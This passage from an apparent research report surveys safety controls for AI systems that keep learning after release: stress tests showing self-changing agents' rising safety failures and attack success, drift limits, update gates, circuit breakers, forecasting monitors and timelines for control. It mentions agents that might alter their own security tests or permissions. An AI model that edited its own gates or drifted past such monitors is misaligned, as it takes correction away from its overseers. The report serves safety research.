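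*SEABench* (2026) tested agents that change themselves as they work. These agents had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for agents that hadn't changed. The self-changing agents also completed more ordinary tasks in all but one of the combinations tested. This was a stress test, so the rates don't show how often the agents would fail in normal use.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. An agent built on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model did harmless web tasks for over 800 steps, storing and reusing its experience. The success rate of attacks against it rose from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to its starting level. The study concludes that this was not random variation, but one agent is weak evidence for that, because a single bad lesson learned by chance could also have a lasting effect.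 *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends testing this kind of drift separately from attacks, using harmless tasks, fixed safety tests and a record of the updates that the system rejected.

Sandboxes are better at finding common problems than rare ones. If 100 copies of CodeBot learn for months and none goes wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), even if the simulated users behaved exactly like real ones. With a million users, that would be about 30,000 copies.

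### Forecasting what a system will become

Sandbox runs could also train a monitor that forecasts a system's behaviour. Each training example would combine CodeBot's state at one pause, the sessions that followed and the test results at a later pause. The monitor might estimate the chance that a customer's CodeBot will comply with more than 2% of harmful requests after 50 more sessions, so that its developer could act before this happened. Pacchiardi and colleagues also want the monitor to give accurate uncertainty estimates and to flag when a copy is becoming harder to predict. The monitor could still fail on real users if small differences in experience quickly lead to large differences in behaviour.

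Existing forecasters have an easier task. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained forecasters for reasoning models that don't change. A forecaster reads one answer and the reasoning behind it, then predicts how likely the model is to repeat that answer, or how removing part of the question would affect that answer. To get training data, the team ran the model ten times on each question. The forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text, and used less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated computation.

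This shows that a model's recorded behaviour can contain information that even strong models miss when they read it. But the forecasters predict what the same model will do next, not how it will change. They also performed well only when they started from the target model's own weights, so a forecaster for CodeBot might need retraining as CodeBot changed.

### Limits on drift

The closest thing to a working version of the drift limit that Barez proposes comes from Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*. Before training, the developer states which requests an update should affect and publishes a hash of the statement as proof. The developer then gives the old and new models the same live requests and estimates the leakage:

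λ = P(the models make different decisions | the request is outside the declared scope).

This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because it only compares the two models. By their basic formula, about 160 requests with no differences would certify leakage below 5% at 95% confidence. A test with a fixed sample size would need only 59, but the extra requests let the developer watch the results as they arrive and stop at any time without making the certificate less reliable.

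When LoRA updates for particular subjects or policies were trained in the ordinary way, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions they changed fell within the declared scope. One medical update to a Qwen model changed 9.9% of decisions outside its scope. Accuracy outside the scope still rose by 1.1 points, so a developer who checked only average accuracy would have missed the changes.

Leakage closely followed the KL divergence between the old and new models on requests outside the scope, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across 256 trained versions. This is more encouraging than the earlier evidence on divergence and forgetting, probably in part because Usama and Qadir measured divergence on the same kind of requests on which they counted changes. Training the new model to match the old one's decisions on unlabelled prompts cut leakage three- to sevenfold for most LoRA updates, enough to certify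 the 5% limit. On one of two models, it also removed part of a small medical improvement.

The method works for multiple-choice questions and similar decisions, but not yet for open-ended chat. In chat, processing requests in different batches was enough to change the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's responses, and the method certified no updates. The certificate also doesn't show whether changes are good. Like an average KL penalty, it could miss an update that makes the model stop refusing malware requests altogether, because such requests are rare. A developer would therefore need a separate, much stricter limit for safety prompts.

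The drift limits certified for successive updates add up. Twenty updates with 5% limits allow 100% drift outside all the declared scopes, so together the certificates no longer limit it. At one update every five hours, that would take about four days. Comparing each version with the original, as the FDA recommends, would avoid this build-up, but the declared scopes would gradually cover more of what CodeBot does.

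### Gates and circuit breakers

A gate decides whether an update may take effect. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) proposes one that can apply an update, adapt it, try it on a small scale or reject it. The gate accepts an update only if, for every protected skill j,

P(change in skill j < −ε) ≤ α,

where ε is the largest acceptable loss and α the acceptable risk of exceeding it. Suppose the developer protects CodeBot's refusal rate, accepts a loss of 2 points and sets α at 5%. If the expected change is zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, the risk is 2.3% and the update can pass. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the risk is 16% and the gate rejects it. Uncertainty alone can therefore block an update, which seems right for safety behaviour.

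But *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that such a gate can miss damage to untested abilities. The system also must not control its own gate. In an example from *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a coding agent may propose new skills but may not change the security tests or expand its own permissions.

Pacchiardi and colleagues use "gating" slightly differently, to mean limiting how much experience a system accumulates. If forecasts for CodeBot are reliable for only 50 sessions, it shouldn't learn from more than 50 without further checks. They also propose circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict the system, or when the system moves towards behaviour that nobody has studied.

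Pausing keeps CodeBot from getting worse, but customers continue to use the current version. If that version may already be unsafe, the developer has to restore an earlier one. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a prototype that does this for text. It stores safety rules and instructions in two files, saves each accepted change as a new version with its reasons and test scores, and restores the files exactly if it rejects a change. Reversing one old lesson in the weights is much harder, as the unlearning experiments showed.

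### One update through a combined pipeline

Suppose CodeBot's developer wants to teach it a new payments library from 5,000 user conversations. The developer states that the update should affect only questions about payments, then trains a candidate model. The log records the starting checkpoint, the conversations, the training settings and the person who approved the run.

The developer tests the candidate's programming skills against both the current version and the original. Average scores aren't enough, because gains in Python could hide losses in Java. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, compares updates with the deployed version and counts the individual cases that got worse. CodeBot's developer could do the same. The developer then runs safety tests, which measure both harmful compliance and over-refusal. The candidate passes, but it changes 8% of decisions outside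 payments when the developer runs it on copies of live requests without showing users its answers. The developer retrains it to stay closer to the current version, and the new candidate passes every check.

The developer then releases the update to 1% of users. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends staged releases like this, with automatic rules for accepting or reversing an update, and stricter checks for systems with more powerful tools. Businesses that build on CodeBot could run their own tests before adopting the update, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes.

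On the fifth day, a user reports that CodeBot's payment code writes card numbers to a log file. The limit on leakage couldn't have caught this, because the fault lies within the declared scope. The developer stops CodeBot's learning, returns the 1% to the previous version and traces the fault to 40 conversations. A candidate trained without them has to go through the whole pipeline again.

| Step | Available now | Prototype | Missing |
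|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Written plans and training tools | Scopes declared before training (Usama and Qadir) | Limits on leakage that work for open-ended chat |
| Log | Hashes and training records | Exact reruns on one GPU | Published exact reruns for very large models |
| Test skills | Benchmarks and regression tests | Counts of cases that got worse (*ContinualDrive*) | Cheap tests that cover most of a general model's skills |
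| Test safety | Sets of harmful and harmless requests | Tests of agents that change themselves (*SEABench*) | Thorough tests that can keep up with frequent updates |
| Release to a few users | Staged releases and A/B tests | Automatic gates that send uncertain updates to a small trial (*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*) | A practical equivalent for millions of separately learning copies |
| Watch | Complaints, usage data and output filters | Tests on copied sessions (*ContextEcho*) and forecasts for fixed models (Levy and colleagues) | Forecasts of how a learning system will change |
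| Keep or reverse | Restoring whole checkpoints | Exact reversal of text changes (*Enmo Safety*) | Quick, reliable removal of one old lesson from shared weights |

A developer with one shared model could run a useful version of this pipeline today. Most of the missing tools matter when updates are very frequent, the system does many kinds of work, or each user has a separate copy.

### What has to come first

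The agendas don't put all the missing pieces in order, but most of the order follows from what each tool needs:

1. Researchers first need a cheap way to measure meaningful changes in open-ended behaviour. Without it, a sandbox has little to record and a drift limit has nothing reliable to measure.
2. They can then build sandboxes with realistic users and run systems through long sequences of updates.
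3. The results would allow them to train forecasters and find out how much drift is dangerous.
4. Developers could then build circuit breakers that act on forecasts, and evaluators could give their reports sensible expiry dates.

For the first step, participants at the seminar described by Kanan and colleagues suggested using smaller sets of tests that still cover a broad range of abilities, and deciding what to test based on changes in the weights or internal features. Tuytelaars reported that models first forget what they learned most slowly, which could also help testers decide what to test.

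Expiry dates show why the order matters, since a developer without sandbox results could only guess at them. Suppose CodeBot's attack success rate rises by half a point every 100 updates in sandbox runs, and the developer allows a rise of one point. The evaluation should then expire after 200 updates, or about six weeks at one update every five hours.

Much other work can proceed in parallel. Forecasting isn't needed for better logs, data attribution, deletion or simple circuit breakers that act when a system fails an existing test. Researchers can also develop tools for tracking internal features now, although they will need behavioural measurements to check those tools.

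Work on new learning rules can also proceed in parallel. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the choice of objective could make systems easier to evaluate. A system rewarded for curiosity would try more of its possible behaviours, which would help evaluators map them, but it could also become more sensitive to small differences. A system that tries to avoid surprise would be more stable, but it might get stuck in bad behaviour. Some people may doubt that any general-purpose learner can be predictable enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that this is possible, but that only evidence from real systems can settle it.

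### Whether this research could speed up dangerous capabilities

Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that work on safer continual learning could also make AI more capable. Explaining how systems might learn helps people who just want stronger systems, and a good test gives those people a target. The researchers compare this with training on human feedback, which made language models safe and steerable enough for public use but probably also sped up progress towards dangerous capabilities.

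They reply that the form continual learning takes may depend on what developers adopt first. If companies build their tools around readable memories, and use them to find faults and share lessons between agents, switching to unreadable weight updates will be harder. Work that makes text memory more useful could therefore reduce risk even if it speeds up progress somewhat. They still ask researchers to have a clear reason to expect that a project won't speed up AI overall, or that the benefit justifies the speedup.

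The safety researchers surveyed were generally sceptical that such work would help safety more than capabilities. One argued that so many people are looking for ways to build continual learning that one more person is unlikely to change which method is adopted. The survey was small, and the proposals changed substantially afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what researchers would think of the final versions.

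The comparison with human feedback also understates the objection. Chan notes that a lack of suitable safety methods could keep learning systems from being deployed. If so, a safety tool could lead companies to release these systems sooner, even if it made none of them more capable.

The risk differs between projects. Realistic sandboxes and better protection against forgetting would directly help developers build stronger learners. Audit logs, deletion checks and independent release gates would add much less capability, and developers already need them for products that update from use, so these seem the safest projects to fund and publish first. Researchers who build sandboxes could share their safety results while limiting access to the parts of the sandboxes most useful for training.

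## Forecasts and past programmes as guides to the time needed

Anyone who funds the research in these agendas needs a rough idea of how long it will take, and whether it will finish before the products it is meant to control arrive. Forecasts about continual learning help a little, but they tend to mix up three dates:

- the working date, when a system can learn from months of experience without losing what it already knew
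- the release date, when customers can use such a system
- the control date, when its developer can test it, trace what it has learned and undo a bad lesson

These dates can come in any order. Cursor was already training Tab on live use in September 2025, so the release date has passed for one narrow product. It isn't clear whether the control date has also passed, because Cursor hasn't described any test that it runs before each Tab update.

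### What forecasters count as success

The podcaster Patel (2025) gives the most carefully defined forecast. He puts even odds on AI being able, by 2032, to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does while working. For example, after six months, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

Patel compares today's methods to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He also found that Claude Code would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. He sees no obvious way to add continuous learning to current models, but notes that seven years is a long time in this field.

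Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with Patel about the problem. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that models generalise far worse than people do. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had told Patel a month earlier that it would take about a decade to fix the faults of AI agents, including their lack of continual learning.

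People at Anthropic were more optimistic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", and Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Neither man defines success in the statements Transformer quotes. Both work for a company that would profit from a solution, though they may know about results that outsiders don't.

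Two researchers who worry about safety disagree about how soon continual learning systems will be widely used, though neither gives a year. Barez wrote in January 2026, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, that continual learning at scale was "pretty far by AI timelines" for frontier models. Chan thinks widely deployed continual learners may arrive soon.

The small survey of safety researchers mentioned in the previous section shows how much the choice of date matters. Five of the seven who answered gave widespread continual-learning agents less than an even chance within three years. One of them put the chance at 40%, but raised it to 65% for working prototypes kept out of wide use by problems with cost, reliability or security.

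The main disagreement about the working date is over research automation. In a reply to Patel's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, put the even-odds date at the end of 2028 instead of 2032. He expects AI to become a superhuman programmer by about then and to speed up the discovery of better learning algorithms. In his scenario, developers add a round of fine-tuning every week, then every day, using more and more data from real work. Composer already updates more often than that, but it is a specialist model, so it only partly supports his forecast.

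Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that reinforcement learning could work much as people learn on the job, by noticing what went well and adjusting. He thinks current models do this worse mainly because they judge their own work badly and learn too little from each example, both of which he considers matters of degree. But he expects companies to automate AI research before their models learn from examples as efficiently as the best people do.

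None of these forecasts gives a date by which continual learning could be controlled. Patel's video editor could meet his standard even if nobody could identify or remove what it had learned from him.

### How the prediction for 2026 turned out

Whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as satisfying. He was wrong by Patel's standard, because no frontier general-purpose model is known to learn by updating its weights during use, let alone to learn any office job as well as a person.

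Other researchers still treat the problem as open. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes a March 2026 paper in which Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik propose combining learning from observation with learning from action, and adding a controller that decides when to use each. The project doesn't seem close to completion, since the plan is to improve the controller over millions of simulated lifetimes, which would require realistic simulators that run faster than real time.

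A more generous standard would count specialist models. Khurram Javed, a continual learning researcher, accepts Tab and Composer as examples in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. But Tab was learning from live use before Douglas made his prediction, so of the two, only Composer's five-hour cycle can count as a success for 2026, and its published gains were small.

Douglas's forecast holds up best if text memory counts as continual learning. In February 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected that skills and context would mostly solve continual learning, and that this would be clear within the year. *Prosaic Continual Learning* made the milder prediction that such methods would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It also notes that they still go wrong. For example, when an irrelevant note appears at the start of the context, Kimi K2.5 keeps bringing it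 up, while Claude ignores it.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* considers whether external memory might be enough for any practical purpose, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. The experiments described earlier only partly support this view, because agents' notes mostly saved time and sometimes did harm.

The prediction seems to have been wrong about weights and partly right about notes, but one missed year is weak evidence about 2028.

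AI companies pay suppliers to build environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that this work will be pointless if models can soon learn such things on the job. The spending is therefore weak evidence that the companies don't expect models to learn this way soon, though they may simply want products that work in the meantime.

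A forecasting platform could avoid the argument about what "satisfying" means by specifying a test. For example, it could ask whether, by the end of 2030, a general-purpose model will have updated its weights from users' conversations at least once a week for six months and passed two checks by an outside evaluator. The evaluator would have to find that the success rate of attacks on the model had stayed within one percentage point of the original, and that the developer could remove a lesson of the evaluator's choice within a week.

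### What DARPA's four-year programme achieved

Past programmes are a useful check on opinions because they show what organised research on continual learning achieved and how long it took. The closest precedent is Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), which the American defence research agency, DARPA, announced in March 2017 and planned to run for four years. Besides better learning, DARPA (2017) asked for ways to monitor a system's behaviour, limit how far it could adapt and intervene when necessary.

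DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018) announced the research teams 14 months later. The programme supported more than 30 groups, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *DARPA Program Applies Neuroscience to Machine Learning* (2019). Its manager, Hava Siegelmann, still listed learning within safety limits as part of the main objective (DARPA, 2019).

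The results of the programme's common evaluation appeared in January 2023, nearly six years after the announcement. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of five systems in simulated worlds. The systems had to find household objects, recognise vehicles and road signs from a drone, drive, explore an open world, or play small parts of the strategy game StarCraft II.

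The evaluation used five measures. Performance maintenance shows whether a system keeps its skill at old tasks. Forward transfer shows whether learning earlier tasks helps with later ones, and backward transfer shows whether learning later tasks helps with earlier ones. The other two compare a system's results and learning speed with those of a system trained on a single task.

Across 18 configurations, the systems met the threshold on 52 of 90 measurements. They met it for forward transfer in 13 configurations, but for performance maintenance in only 3. These counts are approximate, because a table in the same paper gives the total as 45 of 85. A system also failed the performance maintenance threshold if it forgot even a little. Even so, after years of work by many groups, keeping old skills was still much harder than using them to learn new ones.

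Progress could be fast once a team had a measure to aim at. The household robot's score for performance maintenance, where a negative score means forgetting, was −60 at one evaluation, −14 at the next and +4 at the last. The team switched to a learning method designed to reduce forgetting, then tuned it with this measure in mind. At the end, the robot still learned more slowly than robots trained on a single task.

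When the driving system's developers cut the strength of one protection against forgetting to a tenth, its performance maintenance improved from −2.7 to +0.3, although this could be due to chance. They had suspected that the system was protecting half-learned skills, which then interfered with later practice. The weaker protection also roughly halved learning efficiency, so the developers still had to choose between better maintenance and more efficient learning.

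The programme left a lot of work on measurement undone. Baker and colleagues write that the field still had no universally accepted measures of lifelong learning. They didn't measure how much computation the systems used, and found a measure of recovery after a change too unreliable, partly because some systems never fully recovered.

None of the five measures shows whether a person could monitor, limit or correct a system, although DARPA had asked for this in 2017. Some teams built safety components, such as a danger detector for StarCraft, but the common evaluation treated each system as a black box, so it could show progress towards systems that work but not towards systems that people can control.

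L2M began before large language models, and researchers now have much better models and tools, so six years isn't a reliable estimate for a new programme. But a new programme could easily favour task skill over the ability to correct a system again, because task skill is easier to score and teams tend to improve what they are scored on.

### How far the Alberta Plan has got

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out 12 steps for "the next 5–10 years", a period that ends between 2027 and 2032. The steps run from simple learning algorithms to complete agents that plan and help people. The plan starts with the simplest setting that still contains the main difficulties of continual learning.

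Its opening step uses a model that multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results. After each example, the weights change by

w_i ← w_i + α_i · (y* − y) · x_i,

where y is the model's answer, y* is the right one and α_i is the step size for that weight. Most training methods start from one global step size, but here each weight has its own, and the system learns what it should be. Suppose the answer is 2 too low and two inputs both equal 1. A weight with a step size of 0.1 changes by 0.2, but one with a step size of 0.001 changes by only 0.002. Weights that hold lasting knowledge can therefore stay almost still while others learn quickly.

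The next step is to do something similar in networks with many layers, which also have to invent new features and discard useless ones. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Richard Sutton called this step almost the most important, because it "unlocks everything else". He considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm and hopes to have the step working "in the next couple years". About four years into the plan, its second step is still open, though Sutton and colleagues never expected to do the steps strictly in order and had already made progress on some later ones.

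The plan also lost part of its institutional support. By June 2023 DeepMind had closed the Alberta office that the plan's three authors had founded. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reported that Sutton meant to continue through a non-profit called OpenMind Research. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with Javed. Such changes are common enough that schedules for long research programmes should allow for them, though they rarely do.

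Even if Sutton and Javed succeed, a release could come years later. Javed doesn't think developers can add the new algorithms to existing models, because a network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else. Someone would have to train a large model from scratch. He also expects results to get worse before they get better, which large companies with products to sell may not accept.

The plan doesn't give a date for achieving control either. None of its 12 steps is about testing, auditing or correcting a learning system. It also aims for agents that learn in the same way at every moment, with no special training periods, though Sutton and colleagues allow for exceptions. This would remove the period without learning that current safety testing depends on.

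### Why needing all three parts delays the date

A control date requires safety testing, auditability and forgetting control together, which makes it later than the date for any one of them. Suppose that, by some year, each has an 80% chance of being good enough. Each then has a 20% chance of falling short. If no two ever fall short together, something is missing 60% of the time, and the chance of having all three is only 40%. If they always fall short together, the chance is 80%. If they are independent, it is

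0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%.

The real figure is probably somewhat above 51%, because all three depend on the same companies' willingness to pay for the work and on better ways to measure what a model has learned. But some solutions conflict, as replay and deletion do. A system must also learn well enough to be worth using. If that has an independent 80% chance, the joint chance falls to 41%.

Having to meet all three requirements can add years to the time needed. Suppose researchers have a 25% chance each year of meeting each remaining requirement, and progress on each is independent. They would have a 50% chance of meeting a given requirement after about 2.4 years, and a 50% chance of meeting all three after about 5.5 years. An accurate forecast of when safety tests will improve could therefore be years too early as an estimate of when all three requirements will be met.

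### What automated research could speed up

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers in August 2026. If such systems work well, they could greatly shorten the research. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with an 80% success rate was doubling about every four months. At that rate, task length would double nine times over a three-year agenda, a 512-fold increase, for example from one day's work to about two years' work.

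That is a strong reason not to assume that research will continue at its present speed. But the estimate describes technical tasks with clear scores, and nobody knows whether the trend will hold for three years. It is also less relevant to questions that have no reliable answer to score against, such as whether a drift measure predicts real harm.

Automation would help most with experiments that researchers already know how to do. For example, researchers could extend the language-model safety tests from a few updates to a year of updates at Composer's pace. If each update and its tests took half an hour, simulating the year would take about five weeks. Given enough computers, an automated researcher could run hundreds of these sequences at once with different models, methods and random seeds. This would fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence fairly quickly.

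Field trials are much harder to speed up. In the earlier examples, CodeBot's leaked password and OpenAI's goblin habit each took at least three months to find or trace. A trial meant to catch such faults has to last at least that long. If a fault appears, the developer has to fix it and run the trial again, so two rounds could easily take a year.

Suppose a three-year agenda consists of 18 months of technical work and 18 months of trials and outside review. If automation makes the technical work ten times faster, the agenda still takes almost 20 months, and even instant technical work would leave the 18 months of trials and review.

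Developers may also replace a model before its trial ends. If a trial takes a year and the developer replaces its base model every six months, the results will apply to a model two generations old. Researchers can limit this problem by testing methods on several generations of models, but regulators and customers will still want evidence about the current one.

Automation would probably bring the working date forward too, as Kokotajlo expects. Suppose the working date is two years away and the control date five, so products could be on sale for three years without adequate control. If automation doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the gap shrinks to 18 months. If it makes learning research four times as fast but control research only 1.5 times as fast, the gap is still about two years and ten months. L2M's experience suggests that the second case is more likely, unless funders direct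 automated researchers towards control.

### Conditional ranges

The author inferred the ranges below from the evidence in this section and earlier ones; they are not published forecasts. They count time from December 2026 to the control date and assume that developers fund the work steadily. Each range is meant to have about a 50% chance of containing the true date. The right-hand column also assumes that automated researchers can do most of the technical work by 2028.

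| System | Research at about its present speed | With successful research automation |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model with one main job | 1 to 2 years | About 1 year |
| General-purpose assistant that learns through text notes | 2 to 4 years | 1 to 3 years |
| One shared general-purpose model with frequent weight updates | 4 to 7 years | 2 to 4 years |
| A separate general-purpose model for each user, with frequent weight updates | 7 to 15 years, and possibly never | 4 to 10 years |

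The range for a shared general-purpose model is based on the order of research tasks in the previous section. It allows one to two years to find a cheap measure of change in open-ended behaviour, another one to two for realistic sandboxes and long runs, and two to three for drift limits and field trials. With automation, the first two stages might take six months to a year each, while the last would still need one to two years. The estimated time for a model with one main job is much shorter because most of the tools it needs already exist. The developer mainly has to add safety tests, independent records and a deletion routine.

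Early results should change these ranges. If by the end of 2027 nobody has a measure of change in open-ended chat that works across several models, the range for shared general-purpose models should move later by at least a year. If protection against lost refusals still works after a thousand updates, that range should move earlier. A large funding cut, such as the closure of a major laboratory's safety team, could make all the ranges too optimistic.

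### Products may come first

Given these ranges, general-purpose systems that learn in their weights could easily be on sale before anyone can control them properly. If Kokotajlo is right, they might work by the end of 2028, when the automated range for one shared model begins. Patel's forecast of 2032 would leave more time, but Patel also expects companies to release a "broken early version" well before then, because they have a strong incentive to ship any innovation quickly. Customers could therefore be using such systems years before the systems learn as well as a person does.

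Customers may also want to teach their own copies of a model, which is the hardest kind of system to control. Javed complains that Cursor's method makes each user compete with everyone else over what the shared model learns, and says he would rather teach his own copy. Many businesses will probably agree. A developer that waited until it could test and correct millions of separate copies might lose those customers to a less careful competitor, unless buyers or regulators required the same evidence from both.
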